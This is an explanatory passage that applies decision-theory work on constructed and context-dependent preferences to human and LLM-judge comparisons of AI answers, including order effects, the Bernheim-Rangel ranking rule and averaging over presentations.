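The main alternative to a fixed preference is that people construct many of their preferences when asked. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people would choose one gamble over another, yet value the rejected gamble more highly when asked for a number. If a single ranking lay behind both responses, they would have agreed. The difference between pairwise verdicts and single scores raises the same question about judgments of AI answers.

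People can construct a preference from considerations they already hold. The political scientist John Zaller proposed that people hold many considerations about a topic and answer from whichever come to mind. Suppose an annotator has ten considerations about two answers, six favoring A and four favoring B. If the annotator thinks of three at random and goes with the majority, A wins 67% of the time. Now suppose the instructions mention brevity, so the annotator always thinks of one particular point in B's favor, plus two others at random. A then wins only if both of the others favor A, which happens 42% of the time. Mentioning brevity makes B the likely winner, although the ten considerations are the same.

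This account also explains why some verdicts are stable. If nine of the ten considerations favor A, at most one of any three can favor B, so A wins under every wording.

That flexibility is also the account's main weakness. A defender of fixed preferences can say that the ten considerations make up the preference, and that it favors A by six to four. The disagreement is then about whether counting the considerations is the right way to combine them. If they differ in importance and the annotator has never weighed them against each other, there may be nothing in the annotator's mind that determines how to combine them.

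*The precision fallacy* (Thoma, 2026) gives the example of a renter choosing between a small, tasteful apartment with a short commute and a large, tacky one close to nature. The renter may care about all of these things without having an exact rate at which to trade them off. Their choice could then change from Monday to Tuesday without either choice being a mistake about what they really want. An annotator comparing two good AI answers with different strengths could be in the same position.

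### Good reasons to respond to the other options

A changed verdict can also come from a stable set of values. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without looking at something outside them, such as the chooser's aims or norms. In his example, a dinner guest leaves the last apple out of politeness, but would take an apple if there were two. This violates condition α, because adding a second apple changes the guest's choice between the first apple and nothing, but both choices make sense given the guest's manners.

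An added option can also provide information about the other options. In an older example from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a diner orders chicken when the menu has only chicken and steak, but orders steak when it also has frog's legs. The longer menu suggests a better kitchen, where the steak is more likely to be good.

The same thing happens when a third AI answer gives a different date for an event and leads the annotator to recheck the other two. Wernerfelt similarly argues that the middle option can be informative.

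But this defense can excuse any inconsistency. If "the last apple" and "one of two apples" are different options, the guest never faced the same choice twice and cannot have been inconsistent. If every change of context creates new options, no experiment could reveal a context effect. Hudík points out in *When x Becomes x′* that choice theorists have no systematic account of when an option remains the same as the set around it changes.

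Sen's point is most useful when it is tied to a specific reason. Politeness explains why the number of apples matters, and a conflicting date explains why the third answer matters. No similar reason explains why an answer should be better when it is randomly placed on the left.

### The hidden rational agent

Infante and colleagues criticize "preference purification", the attempt to find a person's underlying preferences by removing biases. They argue that it treats a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. Economists study the shell's faults but simply assume that the inner agent has complete, stable preferences.

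To test the assumption, they imagine Joe, who picks whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but also perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control. SuperReasoner's choice might still depend on the position of the cake. SuperReasoner knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how pleasant the cake would be, but logic doesn't determine how much pleasure is worth how much health. If Joe's values don't determine this either, SuperReasoner can take whichever is in front without breaking any rule of reasoning.

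An annotator with unlimited time and knowledge could still be undecided between a warm letter of condolence and a restrained one. Removing mistakes would not give that annotator a preference. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices have a right answer. If several companies sell identical energy, for example, a customer who pays more than necessary has made a mistake. So has an annotator who is asked which of two sums is correct and picks the wrong one.

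Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, replies that purification can rest on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, and so doesn't need an inner agent. The purified preferences would be the ones a person ought to have in order to be consistent, whether or not they already exist in the person's mind.

Thoma grants that people ought to be consistent but argues that consistency alone doesn't determine which preference they should adopt. The undecided renter could become consistent by always choosing the small apartment or by always choosing the large one. If the renter's existing desires support both equally well, an economist who picks one has added a preference instead of discovering it. Thoma warns that economists then tend to insert their own values, such as a preference for healthy food. A developer who decides how much weight an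 output's length "should" have takes the same risk.

### Ranking only where choices agree

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a way to use people's choices without deciding whether a true preference lies behind them. They describe each choice by its available options and its ancillary conditions, features of the situation that may affect the choice but should not count in the evaluation. Roughly, option A ranks above option B if B is never chosen when A is available. If people sometimes choose A and sometimes B when both are available, the rule ranks neither above the other.

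The table applies the rule to one annotator's invented choices.

| Pair | A first | B first | Question reworded | Third answer added | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe conversions: A is correct, B is wrong | A | A | A | A | A above B |
| Condolence letters: A is warm, B is restrained | A | B | A | B | None |
| Summaries of a lease: A mentions the right to leave early, B omits it | A | A | A | B | None at first |

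Evidence of a mistake can change the rule's result. In the third pair, suppose the third answer falsely said that the tenant had no right to leave early, and this led the annotator to reject A. Bernheim and Rangel allow researchers to remove a situation in which something confused or manipulated the chooser, but they want a rigorous justification for each removal, since otherwise researchers could delete any choice they disliked. With that column removed, A ranks above B. The condolence letters can't be ranked in this way, because neither order is more misleading than the other.

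The rule also requires separating an option from its presentation. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if someone else made the choice. A car's color would, so it is part of the car, whereas the time at which a person chooses is part of the act of choosing. By this test, an AI answer's length is part of the answer, because the eventual reader has to read every word. Its position on the annotator's screen is part of the presentation, because the reader never sees it.

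The rule never produces a cycle. If it ranks A above B and B above C, then A must win when all three are available, because A's presence rules out B and B's presence rules out C. C therefore cannot rank above A. But C might still beat A in some presentation order when B is absent, which would leave A and C unranked relative to each other.

Real verdicts are noisy, so a single stray verdict could undo a ranking if researchers applied "never" literally. They could instead require A to win more than half the time under every presentation. With a score gap d and a position term b, A passes in both orders only if d is larger than the absolute value of b. At b = 1, a gap of 2 is enough and a gap of 0.5 is not. A judge with a position term as large as *BayesJudge* estimated for Claude Haiku 4.5 could rank only the pairs with the largest score gaps.

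Testing more presentations can only remove rankings, and the rule is least likely to rank the close pairs that developers often care about most. Infante and colleagues call the basic version "rather unhelpful". Thoma considers the gaps an advantage, because a ranking should be incomplete if the person's preferences are. A reward model cannot leave such gaps. Even if developers train it only on pairs that pass the rule, it will still score each condolence letter, and one score will almost certainly be higher.

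### What an average over presentations measures

Developers more often average over presentations, for example by showing answers in random order. This gives the chance that an annotator picks answer A when the presentation is chosen at random. That chance is defined even if the annotator has no fixed preference.

Averaging verdicts over the two orders can hide large differences between annotators. One annotator might pick A 60% of the time in either order. Another might pick A 90% of the time when it comes first and 30% when it comes second. Both average 60%, but the second annotator usually picks whichever output comes first.

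An average also depends on how often each presentation appears. It is natural to weight two orders equally, but there is no such natural weighting for wordings or third answers. Suppose A wins 70% of comparisons with B under one wording and 40% under another. If the wordings are equally common, A wins 55%. If three quarters of the questions use the second wording, A wins 47.5%, and B comes out ahead.

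The choice of weights is easier to defend when the average has a stated purpose. A developer who wants to predict what visitors to a website will choose should use the orders, wordings and sets of answers that those visitors will see. The average is then a forecast of behavior, but to call it the annotators' underlying preference, the developer must also assume that the effects of the different presentations cancel out.

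### Verdicts from people and from LLM judges

When the judges are people, the dispute about fixed preferences affects whose values a model learns. If a developer overrides annotators' verdicts on the condolence letters to make them consistent, the model may learn the developer's taste instead of theirs.

Developers use an LLM judge to estimate something else, usually people's verdicts or the correctness of an answer. They can check whether its estimates are good without settling whether the judge has preferences of its own. If correcting for order makes its verdicts better predictors of people's choices, the correction is justified, even if the judge has no "true preference".

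Repeatability is a weak test of an LLM judge. The judges that Dutta and Moharir tested repeated 99% of their verdicts but agreed with human preferences on only 67% of the comparisons that had human labels.

Human verdicts are an imperfect standard too. Participants in Wu's study agreed with the original HH-RLHF labels only 56% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. If people reverse their choice between two answers when the order changes, no single verdict can match them in both orders. The developer therefore has to specify the target, such as the share of a certain group who would pick A when shown both answers in random order. That share has a definite value even if nobody in the group has a fixed preference. For the recipe conversion, the target is the correct weight in grams, so a judge that changes its verdict with the order must be wrong at least once.
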